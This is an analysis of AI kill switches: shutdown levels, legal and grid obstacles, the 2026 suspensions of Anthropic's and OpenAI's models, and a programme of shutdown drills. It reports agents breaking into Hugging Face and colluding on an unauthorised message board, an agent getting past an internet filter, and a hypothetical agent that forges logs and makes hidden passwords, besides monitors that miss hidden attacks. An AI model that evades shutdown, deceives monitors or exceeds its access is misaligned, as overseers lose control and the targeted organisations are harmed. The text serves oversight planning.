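A mechanism that stops an AI system in an emergency is commonly called a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares it to the systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become dangerous. A refinery has one operator and one site, whereas an AI system depends on many organisations, each of which can stop a different part of it. The organisation with technical control over a given part may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

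The table below combines CSET's examples with a ladder of responses from *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper. The entries on chips and on how broad each stop is are partly a matter of judgement.

| Level | Who controls it | Breadth of the stop | How the stop can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) | The company running it | One task or one program | Monitoring misses what the agent is doing |
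| Account | Developer or cloud provider | One customer | The agent holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| Model service | Developer | Every customer using that model | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators | One address or many | One missed connection keeps the agent online |
| Chip | Data centre operator or cloud provider | One processor or many | The system is also running on other chips |
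| Data centre | Its operator | Every customer in the building | The operator refuses or cannot be reached |
| Power | Utility, grid operator or government | A whole site, with effects on the grid | Backup generators keep the site running |

How much to shut down depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block one account or internet address without other customers noticing. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader shutdowns at once, which disrupt more people and take more coordination.

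CSET suggests that anyone ordering a shutdown needs to know where the incident is coming from, which shutdown measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. A tabletop exercise can check the contact list, but verification is harder because someone has to look for copies that are still running.

Companies already sell narrow kill switches. Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and then block the passwords and permissions the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. But ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a July 2026 survey by Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.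 Kiteworks had forecast 60%. It sells data security software, so it has an interest in the result, and some of the 79% may have a switch they have never tested.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence, so that a government could stop them by withholding the licence. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to strengthen them against determined attackers, and countries with access to the chips would have to cooperate.

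### Why cutting the power may not work

Utilities have disconnected whole military bases for exercises, but quickly disconnecting a data centre may not be legal in the United States. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could cut its power swiftly "within the law".

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that power grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for an emergency in which a computing facility harms people thousands of miles away. Officials could ask a court for an order, but the AI might copy itself to another site in the meantime.

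Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent, so it can't turn the agent off. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates extra passwords for itself. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

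The legal finding matters most in cases like this. In a national catastrophe, officials might disregard the law. If the agent could move to new computers faster than a court could act, cutting the power would achieve little even if it were legal. Sites that run a finished model are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that train one. The paper covers only US law, and a judge might interpret it differently.

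Even a lawful order might not stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest concentration of data centres, has had at least three such events:

- In July 2024 about 70 data centres switched to backup power after a high-voltage line failed, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by alchristie, in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* counts 60, with a combined demand of 1.5 gigawatts, and adds that they stayed off the grid for hours because the automatic return failed.
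- In February 2025 about 40 data centres did the same when another line malfunctioned.
- On 22 July 2026 equipment failed on a line in Ashburn, and data centres using more than 3 gigawatts moved to backup power. Dominion Energy, the local utility, stressed that it had not disconnected them and that their own control systems had made the switch (theenergynewsbeat, in *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*).

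A generator that starts by itself is a success on a military base, but it could keep an AI running after officials cut the grid power. They would have to shut down the generators too, which means getting the operator's cooperation or entering the site. Backup power doesn't always work, though. In 2023, Cloudflare's building in Oregon lost power because its generators and batteries failed.

The Virginia events also suggest a type of failure that might appear only in a full-scale shutdown. When a large amount of demand disappears, power plants briefly produce more electricity than the grid needs, which can damage equipment or cause a blackout. A manager at PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, had told the Journal that he worried about a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. The July 2026 event was that large, about 3% of PJM's demand at the time. Lights flickered from Chicago to Boston and Miami,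 but operators stabilised the grid within minutes.

Disconnecting every large data centre in a region at once could shock the grid more than disconnecting a single building, and reconnecting them all could cause another shock. An exercise that disconnects one building at a time would not reveal this problem. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, argues that grid policy should cover how data centres behave as well as what they cost. Such rules would also make a deliberate shutdown safer.

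### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was a restricted version of Mythos 5, which was open only to selected organisations because it could find weaknesses in software. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using either model.

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1:00 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
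| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from the Commerce Department arrives, imposing export controls |
| 12 June, by 9:59 p.m. | Customers' programs get errors when they call either model |
| 15 June | Anthropic meets Commerce officials |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* attributes the 90-minute deadline to an Axios report. *Grounded*, in the newsletter aicentral, gives the time of the errors, which other accounts do not confirm. If that time is right, the shutdown took less than five hours from the letter and about nine hours from the phone call.

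Anthropic withdrew the models only after the letter arrived. A source told Axios that the company had responded to the phone call by asking what the threat was so that it could fix it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards.

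Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) traces the order to a phone call from the chief executive of Amazon, whose researchers had written the report describing the jailbreak. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular AI model. The government apparently found a law to use quickly, perhaps because it was ordering a company to restrict its own service, which is different from asking a utility to cut off a customer.

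The government had banned foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. Participants in a tabletop exercise could have found this problem by asking how the company would cut off only foreign users.

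The stop seems to have reached the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since Anthropic later promised to restore access there. It did not test whether anyone could stop an AI that resists, because the company cooperated and the models did nothing to keep running. It may not have removed the danger either. Anthropic said that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. If several models share a dangerous ability, a future halt of only one of them would inconvenience its users without removing the danger.

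Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could switch to them, and aicentral reports that the error messages directed them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Mythos 5 users had probably built more around Mythos 5. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the order.

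Some companies may not have known they were using the models, because some software automatically adopts the newest version. The National Law Review advised customers to search their internal tools, customer systems and test environments for anything that still called Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Nobody appears to have published how many customers switched successfully or how much work they lost, so the suspension provides little evidence of how well the fallback worked.

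Mondaq notes that under Anthropic's standard terms, the company can suspend a service that becomes illegal and is not liable for customers' losses. The article gives the example of an accountancy practice that uses an AI agent to sign up clients. The practice might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for months could be disastrous.

Turning the models back on took much longer than turning them off. Over 18 days, Anthropic negotiated with the government, trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and let government researchers test it. Mythos 5 returned first, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 followed on Anthropic's own services and was due on cloud platforms later. At first, many subscribers could use Fable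 5 for only half of their weekly allowance.

Anthropic also agreed to give the government new models for testing before release. Hospital staff restart the records system when the software is ready, but a government that orders a halt also has to decide when it is satisfied. If the order doesn't give the reason for the halt, the company has to guess what to fix. Organisers rehearsing an AI shutdown should therefore ask officials to write down the conditions for lifting the halt.

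### OpenAI's pauses of training and tool use

OpenAI's pauses followed an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research organisation METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A shutdown order would not have helped before then, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to shut down.

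OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It announced the pause on 18 August and also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026). On 20 September, another agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run and said that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

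The statement's wording was ambiguous. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it do things such as search the web or run programs, so the statement could cover much more than training. News reports, however, mostly described a training pause. The Associated Press also gave a different reason for it, linking it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. An engineer following an internal order with the same wording would need to know exactly which models and tools "defined broadly" included.

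These pauses were easier than the June suspension in most respects. OpenAI didn't need approval from a court or government, it knew where its own training was running, and its managers decided when to restart. The pauses seem mainly to have delayed the company's own work, so they hardly tested a fallback for customers. They showed that a company can stop expensive work voluntarily, at least for a few weeks, although outsiders have mainly the company's word for how complete the stop was.

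OpenAI resumed its largest run believing its safeguards were good enough, but an agent escaped its limits again within weeks. The new incident may have been unrelated to the faults OpenAI had fixed. After the September pause, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. An exercise could make that decision more rigorous by setting a test in which agents must fail to escape before training restarts.

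OpenAI has also changed how it decides to stop an agent. Axios describes a system in which an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so they pause it even when they can't decide. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The company also wants severe incidents to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

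The 30-minute rule helps only if the monitor detects the incident. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks designed to be hidden, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight every time, missed 20 every time and caught the other 12 only sometimes. OpenAI's monitor may perform differently, and real incidents may be easier to spot than these attacks. But a team that rehearses only its response to alerts would learn nothing about incidents that don't trigger an alert.

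### What workers lose when a service goes off

The best-known study of an AI shutdown's effect on work dates from 2023. On 31 March that year, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI could do this by checking where users were connecting from, but that would not have been enough to comply with the 2026 order on nationality.

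*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after ChatGPT was blocked in Italy. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks also rose, so some of the recovery probably came from people who kept using ChatGPT, which would count as a failure in a shutdown meant to halt its use.

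The result varied with the method of analysis. The same economists later studied more than 36,000 programmers and found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. An organisation planning a halt should not assume a 50% loss is typical, or that it would last only two days.

Effects on firms are harder to measure. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the block than those in less exposed companies. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the gap does not measure lost output. Accidental outages are useful for research because nobody chooses when they happen. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that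 trading in US shares fell when ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some investors waited for it to return.

All this evidence comes from a period when most people used AI as a chatbot and could do without it. Companies now have agents that write much of their software and deal with customers, so losses from a shutdown could be larger and last longer. The estimates also come from blocks that affected only one country or one company's service, when people could switch to something else.

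### The shutdown bills and orders of 2026

American politicians proposed several kinds of kill switch after the summer's incidents.

| Measure | Date | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Late July | Make developers able to throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order it | Stalled as of 20 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 15 September | Have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents | Introduced |
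| California executive order | 18 September | Set up an expert panel to study a kill switch, among other safety measures | Issued by the governor |
| AI Emergency Button Act | 24 September | Require kill switches for advanced AI | Introduced in the House; the Senate blocked a fast-track attempt on a separate bill of the same name on 16 September |

The California order does not require anyone to build a kill switch, and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill requiring them about two years earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026). The federal bills were still proposals in mid-November, according to CSET. Some of them would work at the levels that developers already control. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would make a company disable or throttle a number of technical processes, with no physical switch involved, according to DW.

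Other countries are considering similar powers. A British member of parliament has proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down an AI system or a data centre if there are reasonable grounds to believe it has been compromised and is likely to cause large-scale disruption or loss of life. The EU's AI Act already lets authorities order the withdrawal of some high-risk systems, according to Mondaq, but it's unclear how that would work for an AI hosted outside the EU.

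Published descriptions of the American bills focus on who could order a stop and what companies would have to be able to do, and none mentions compulsory drills. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize current proposals for settling who should decide to stop a system but neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. An article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes a proposal for reporting incidents to a federal department within seven days. Such reports could help people learn from a failed shutdown, but they would come far too late to start a shutdown.

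NIST's standards could fill part of the gap if they required companies to test their switches regularly. US law already requires the military to run regular tests by cutting the power at a minimum number of bases every year. A law that required only a working switch would not ensure that anyone had ever used it, and the Kiteworks survey suggests that most companies never have.

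## A mix of exercises for halting AI

The stops of 2026 tested only parts of a halt. Researchers have proposed several kinds of rehearsal, but people appear to have held only tabletops. A programme combining all four formats could check most parts of a halt for much less than the cost of switching off AI nationwide for a day.

### Proposals, and what has come of them

The most specific proposal is the stand-down drill, which Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends for any organisation thinking of using AI agents. The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to systems and is no longer doing anything. An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Telling the model to stop achieves little if the harness lets the agent keep using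 its tools.

The article argues that organisations must run the drill on agents working as a team, citing the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A drill on one agent would miss what the others could do for it, such as finishing its task or restarting it. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so ordinary commercial agents may be easier to stop. The article does not report any such drill.

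Other proposals are more general. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends regular emergency drills for the US federal government. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, recommends that each AI developer write an escalation protocol, which sets out who must be told and who decides as an incident gets worse, and hold regular training exercises on it. Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A year later, the officials in Shamir and colleagues' European tabletops still had none.

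The Loss of Control Playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls for "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans". It also recommends red teaming, in which people play attackers, to find failures that could spread between connected systems.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) helps organisers decide what to rehearse by separating accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from incidents in which an AI deliberately undermines human control. For accidents it recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. Against a hostile AI it recommends measures that people authorise step by step and keep in place until they have removed the threat. Organisers could rehearse a circuit-breaker live, because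 it is easy to reset. They can realistically rehearse the harshest measures against a hostile AI, such as shutting down power and factories, only in tabletops and simulations.

Of these exercises, only the tabletops have been publicly carried out, including RAND's four American runs and the three in Europe. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four American runs doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, vehicles and infrastructure, and wanted to know how to shut down only the riskiest systems.

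Developers have promised better ways to stop their systems, but none appears to have publicly committed to rehearsing a pause on a fixed schedule. According to Axios, Salesforce says its agent kill switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, and a drill could check that claim. The closest thing to an adversarial rehearsal took place at Anthropic, where METR spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring system. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. But it tested whether the system could be fooled, not whether anyone could stop an agent.

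Many developers also publish frontier safety policies, which commit them in advance to precautions once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that China make such policies compulsory, and compares this approach to fire-resistant buildings, which prevent disasters, rather than fire escapes. A halt is more like a fire escape, and a developer with an excellent safety policy may never have practised one. China's 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI services come closer to preparing companies for a halt, because they set four levels of severity and ask companies to prepare for emergencies and review their responses afterwards.

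### Matching each part of a halt to a format

The cheapest format that can test one part of a halt may be useless for testing another. The table below is a judgement based on evidence from hospitals, bases, broadcasters and internet companies.

| Part of the halt | Cheapest useful format | What to measure | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Tabletop | Whether players name the same person and the same threshold | A court that reads the law differently |
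| Relaying the order | Simulated, with real messages | Minutes from signing the order to reaching the person at the controls | Networks that fail in a real incident |
| Stopping agents | Live, inside a developer | Time until the last agent acts, and copies left running | An AI that hides better than the organisers expected |
| Working without AI | Live in one organisation or sector, with outside help barred | Work completed, and times an observer had to step in | Tiredness and backlogs after the first day |
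| Shared dependencies | Live everywhere, for minutes | Services that fail unexpectedly | Failures that take hours to develop |
| Restart | Live, from cold | Time to normal service, and work lost or done twice | A restart after weeks off |

### Who can order a halt, and how the order travels

A tabletop exercise on who has the authority to halt an AI service needs the developer's duty manager, a cloud provider, a government lawyer and someone from a large customer. The facilitator gives them ambiguous evidence, such as an agent that has copied some files to an unknown server, and asks each player to write down privately whether they would halt the service now. If the answers differ, the group has no agreed threshold, which an open discussion might have hidden because people tend to follow whoever speaks first. Before they leave, the players write down the conditions for restarting the service,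 which the government had not done when it ordered the June suspension.

In the simulated exercise, staff receive the order through the phones and inboxes they would use in an emergency. Everyone should be able to tell that the message is an exercise, and the real controls should accept only orders with a code that exercise messages never contain. Otherwise, an engineer could switch off a live service by mistake.

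The same exercise can cover reporting to the authorities. According to Zhang and colleagues, California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that has never prepared such a report during an incident may find that the engineers who know the facts are also the ones trying to stop the system.

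### Stopping a team of agents

Suppose a developer has 200 agents working together on an ordinary software project. The organisers secretly add 20 decoys, harmless programs that stand in for forgotten or hidden copies. Some decoys have their own passwords, some run on rented computers, and a few will start themselves a day later. The drill might go as follows:

1. Without warning the response team, the organisers order a stop while the agents are in the middle of their tasks.
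2. The team halts the agents and cancels their passwords, network access and scheduled jobs.
3. Observers check the logs of the systems that the agents had been using. They don't rely on the agents' own reports or on the harness, since either could be wrong.
4. The organisers reveal how many decoys are still running and how long the last real agent kept acting.
5. The team restores access, and observers watch for several days for any agent that resumes an old task without permission.

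The last step matters because Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI could leave dormant copies on other devices and wait until people relax the restrictions. Organizers who end a drill as soon as activity stops would record a success even if such copies remained.

If the team finds all 20 decoys, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 14%. After a year of monthly drills without a miss, the team would have found 240 decoys and the limit would be just over 1%, provided the organisers hid the decoys in new places each time. The limit applies only to copies hidden in ways the organisers thought of.

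Sceptics can therefore fairly object that rehearsing with cooperative systems teaches people little about stopping one that resists. Somani and colleagues add that models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so a model that stops in every drill might not stop in an emergency. Unannounced drills during ordinary work reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a capable model might still recognise a drill.

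Cooperative drills are still worth holding because a halt can fail in many ways even when the AI does not resist. An attempt to halt any system would fail if the password list were missing, the system restarted automatically or the engineer lacked the right permissions, and an attacker could exploit all three faults. Engineers should find and fix these faults before they run harder tests.

They can then add resistance gradually. People can play the AI, as METR's attackers did when they looked for ways past Anthropic's monitoring. Engineers can also instruct agents to avoid being stopped, inside a replica with no internet connection. This is riskier because the agents could escape, as they did from the test of hacking ability that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The developer should begin with weaker models and give each agent only the access its task requires, a precaution that Stix and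 colleagues recommend for AI in general. It should also have someone outside the replica ready to cut its power.

If an agent in these tests finds a way to keep running, engineers can close that route. But a test in which every agent fails shows only that these models failed with these instructions, not that a much more capable AI would fail too.

### A working day without AI

To test its fallback, an organisation turns off every AI tool for a full working day. Staff must not use a competitor's model, a chatbot on a personal phone or a copy of an open-weight model on the office computers, because a wide halt could remove these too. Italian programmers used tools to get round their country's block on ChatGPT in 2023, so organisers should expect some people to cheat. An anonymous questionnaire the next morning would probably reveal more cheating than a warning beforehand would prevent.

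Ten companies in one sector could hold the exercise on the same day. One insurer processing claims by hand can hire temporary staff, but ten doing so at once may compete for staff from the same agencies. A joint exercise would test this without involving the rest of the economy.

Live tests can also harm patients or customers. Before a live test, a hospital should check that staff can do each task without AI while the AI is still available, for example by having doctors do colonoscopies unaided and a colleague review them. If nobody can safely do a tool's job by hand, the hospital should leave the tool on and record this as a serious finding. Observers need the authority to turn any tool back on at once. Companies that use AI to detect fraud or dangerous equipment faults need to take the same precautions.

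Each exemption makes the test weaker, though, and organisations have an incentive to claim that everything is critical. Camp Humphreys exempted so much that its blackout covered only selected buildings. Three rules would help:

- The organisation publishes what it exempted and roughly what share of its AI use that represents.
- Nobody can exempt the same tool two years running unless staff have practised working without it in some other way, such as on fictional cases.
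- Organisers describe the exercise by what was off. If a hospital kept its scan-reading AI on, it has not rehearsed working without AI in radiology.

A test with many exemptions can still be useful if the exemptions are clear in its report. For example, an organisation that keeps 40% of its AI running during the test can still learn something about shutting down the other 60%.

### Fifteen minutes everywhere

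A test that stops one AI provider at a time will tend to pass because customers can often switch to another, much as the tenth region could borrow staff from the other nine. If every provider stopped together, software that switches automatically between them would have no working provider to use. Some companies might also discover that a supplier's product relied on AI.

A short synchronised halt would reveal these problems. At an agreed time, every participating provider would stop answering requests for 15 minutes and instead return a message identifying the interruption as a drill. Each customer could then test its own equipment, as in the soft tests before the end of analogue television. Providers could begin with a one-minute halt at a quiet hour, then try five minutes, and reach 15 minutes during working hours only if the shorter halts went well.

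A fifteen-minute halt is long enough to reveal a payment system that freezes when its fraud checker stops responding, but too short to reveal an office that copes for an hour and then runs out of staff. It might also miss an overload, since metastable failures can take a longer disruption to trigger. Some overloads might occur when customers' programs all reconnect, so providers need a tested way to reject requests before they try even a one-minute halt.

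Companies will resist a halt that loses them money and exposes their weaknesses. They would have one less reason to resist if every provider halted at the same time, because none would lose customers to a competitor that stayed on. A voluntary agreement between competitors to stop selling together might raise problems under competition law, so a government should invite or order the halt. Officials in Shamir and colleagues' tabletops thought that public funding and purchasing could give governments leverage to obtain information from developers. Governments could use the same leverage to make drills a condition of their contracts. Companies may also be more willing to take part if the regulator publishes national results quickly but gives each company time to fix its own faults before naming it.

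Open-weight models are harder to halt because the developer cannot switch off the copies that people have downloaded. Cloud companies can stop copies on the machines they rent out if they know which customers are running them. The organisers could test this by running an open-weight model on computers rented under ordinary accounts and seeing whether the cloud company finds it. Copies on private machines would keep running through any drill and probably through any real halt.

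The after-action report should therefore estimate how much AI use continued. Stopping 90% of AI use would be a good rehearsal for withdrawing a faulty commercial model, but a poor one for stopping criminals from using an open-weight model. To prepare for criminal use, governments need to rehearse other responses, such as protecting likely targets. Organisers must also decide whether a local open-weight model is an acceptable fallback. It probably is if the halt is because one company's model is faulty, but it isn't if officials fear that all advanced models are dangerous.

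### Restarting from cold

The cheapest live restart is one that a provider needs anyway for maintenance. The provider takes down a whole regional service, including the tools that engineers use to repair it, and lets a backlog of requests build up. Engineers then bring everything back in the right order. They measure when customers can use the service normally again, because it can be running hours before it has cleared the backlog.

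Agents need an additional check, because some will have stopped halfway through a task. An agent that had paid an invoice but not recorded the payment might pay it again after the restart. The organisers should choose some sample tasks before the exercise and compare them with the records afterwards.

Somebody also has to decide that an emergency restart is safe. Organisers can rehearse this by giving the approving official the evidence that engineers would have at the time, including signs of one fault that should prevent a restart. If the official approves anyway, the written conditions were too vague or nobody checked them.

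### One year's programme and its cost

The following programme is an illustration, not an official plan, and its figures are assumptions. It covers one country for one year:

- four tabletops on authority
- two simulated exercises on relaying the order
- a one-hour stop of the agents at each of five developers every month
- one working day without AI at each of ten organisations
- one 15-minute halt nationwide
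- one regional service taken down for four hours and restarted from cold.

As in the earlier example, suppose AI supports $100 million of output per working hour. In a national halt lasting an eight-hour day, the fallback replaces 60% of it, so the country loses $320 million. The live exercises need further assumptions:

- The five developers' own agents produce 0.5% of the national output that depends on AI, and nobody does their work during a stop. Twelve one-hour stops would lose $6 million.
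- The ten organisations produce 1%, and their fallback replaces 60% of it, so they lose $3.2 million.
- The nationwide halt is too short for anyone to start using a fallback. It loses a quarter of an hour of output, or $25 million.
- The regional service supports 2%, and its customers' fallback replaces 60%, so they lose $3.2 million.

Each low or high figure in the table comes from changing one assumption in that row. Developers might catch up on half of the lost work later, or lose an extra hour after each stop. The ten organisations might replace 80% of their output or only 20%. Organisers might hold the nationwide halt at a quiet hour, when people use a tenth as much AI, or people might need another 45 minutes to get back to work. The regional customers might replace 80% of their output, or the restart might take 12 hours instead of four.

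| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly stops at five developers | $3.0m | $6.0m | $12.0m |
| Ten organisations, one day each | $1.6m | $3.2m | $6.4m |
| Nationwide halt of 15 minutes | $2.5m | $25.0m | $100.0m |
| Regional shutdown and restart | $1.6m | $3.2m | $9.6m |
| Staff and organisers | $12.3m | $12.3m | $12.3m |
| Total | $21.0m | $49.7m | $140.3m |
| Share of one national day | 7% | 16% | 44% |

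The staff costs are also rough estimates. Each tabletop costs $30,000, including writing the scenario, and each simulated exercise costs $1.1 million, the cost of the command-post exercise in TOPOFF 3. Each developer stop costs $12,000, and each organisation's day costs $375,000, the middle of the range for a military blackout. The nationwide halt needs about $5 million for publicity and a helpline, and the restart needs $500,000. The comparison leaves out the staff costs of a national day, so it slightly overstates the programme's relative cost.

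On these assumptions, the programme costs about a sixth as much as one national day. The nationwide halt, including its publicity and helpline, accounts for $30 million of the central total. Without it, the programme would cost just under $20 million, or 6% of a national day, but would not show what happens when all providers stop together.

The result depends on how much work relies on AI. If AI supports $10 million of output an hour, a national day costs only $32 million, and the programme still costs half that because its staff costs do not shrink. If AI supports $1 billion an hour, the programme costs about 12% of a national day. Rehearsals should therefore become better value as countries depend more on AI, although they also become riskier.

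These sums leave out injuries, frightened customers and damaged trust. They also leave out the difference in what each option would reveal. The programme rehearses the parts of a halt mostly in separate exercises, some monthly and others only once or twice, whereas a national day would test all the parts together. It could reveal a staff shortage across all sectors at once, which none of the cheaper exercises could.

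### Power cuts at data centres and real outages

Some evidence can be gathered at almost no extra expense because it comes from interruptions that happen anyway. Utilities sometimes ask large customers to use less power when supply is short, which is known as curtailment or demand response. In 2025 Google agreed with two American utilities to reduce the power its machine learning work uses at such times. A Texas law from the same year requires new data centres and other very large customers to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. The switches and contact lists that companies set up to comply could also be useful in a halt.

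A data centre can respond to a curtailment request by delaying training, moving work to another site, slowing its chips or starting its own generators. Only some of these reduce the amount of AI running. In Northern Virginia, generators kept the computers going. The operator should therefore record both the power its computers use and the power it draws from the grid. It should also record when the request arrived, when the computers slowed down, which work stopped, and how long that work took to resume.

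If regulators collected these records, they would learn how fast each operator can cut its computing and whether anyone answers the phone at night. The records would show little about fallbacks, because operators usually delay training first and keep customer services running. Curtailment is also a poor test of a full stop, since most requests are for a reduction that lasts a few hours.

Unplanned outages can fill part of this gap, because customers have no warning. A service that is available 99.5% of the time is off for about 44 hours a year, far longer than any nationwide drill in the programme. After each outage lasting more than, say, 30 minutes, the provider could ask a random sample of customers what stopped working, what they used instead, and how much lost work they recovered. Asking whether they switched to another provider would also show how much outside help they used.

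Outages are not representative of halts, though, because a provider's own faults tend to affect one service at a time. The customers who suffered most may also be the least willing to admit it. The provider has a reason to play down the damage, so a regulator or university should run the survey.

### Moving up a level, or stopping

Organisers need rules for when to attempt a larger exercise, and should write them before they know the results. The numbers below are suggestions that an organisation would have to adjust.

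- Move from tabletops to simulated exercises when every player names the same person to give the order and the same deputy, and the written order states exactly which systems to stop.
- Move to live stops inside a developer when ten orders in a row, sent at random times, reach the person at the controls within the target time. Ten passes rule out only a failure rate above about 26%, but a failure at this level would cause little harm.
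- Move to whole organisations after three monthly stops in a row with no decoy left running and no agent that resumed a task without permission.
- Move to a nationwide halt only after a regional service has restarted from cold on time, and after every exempted organisation has shown that its exemption works. Begin with one minute.
- Hold a longer nationwide halt only to answer a question that a shorter or more local exercise cannot.

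After a serious failure, organisers should fix the fault and repeat the same exercise before attempting a larger one. They should also go back a level when there is a major new model, a new cloud provider or a change in who gives the order, because they passed the earlier exercises with a different system.

During a live exercise, the organisers should switch everything back on if anyone is in danger, if a real emergency begins elsewhere, or if observers can't keep up with how often they need to step in. Before each exercise, the organisers should set a time by which the restart must begin. If the restart takes twice as long as planned, they should cancel the next exercise and investigate.

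If observers find an AI agent still running that nobody at the company recognises, the organisers should end the exercise but leave the systems off, because they may have found a real incident. They need to agree on this beforehand with the person who has the authority to order a real halt, and that person should be on call throughout the drill.
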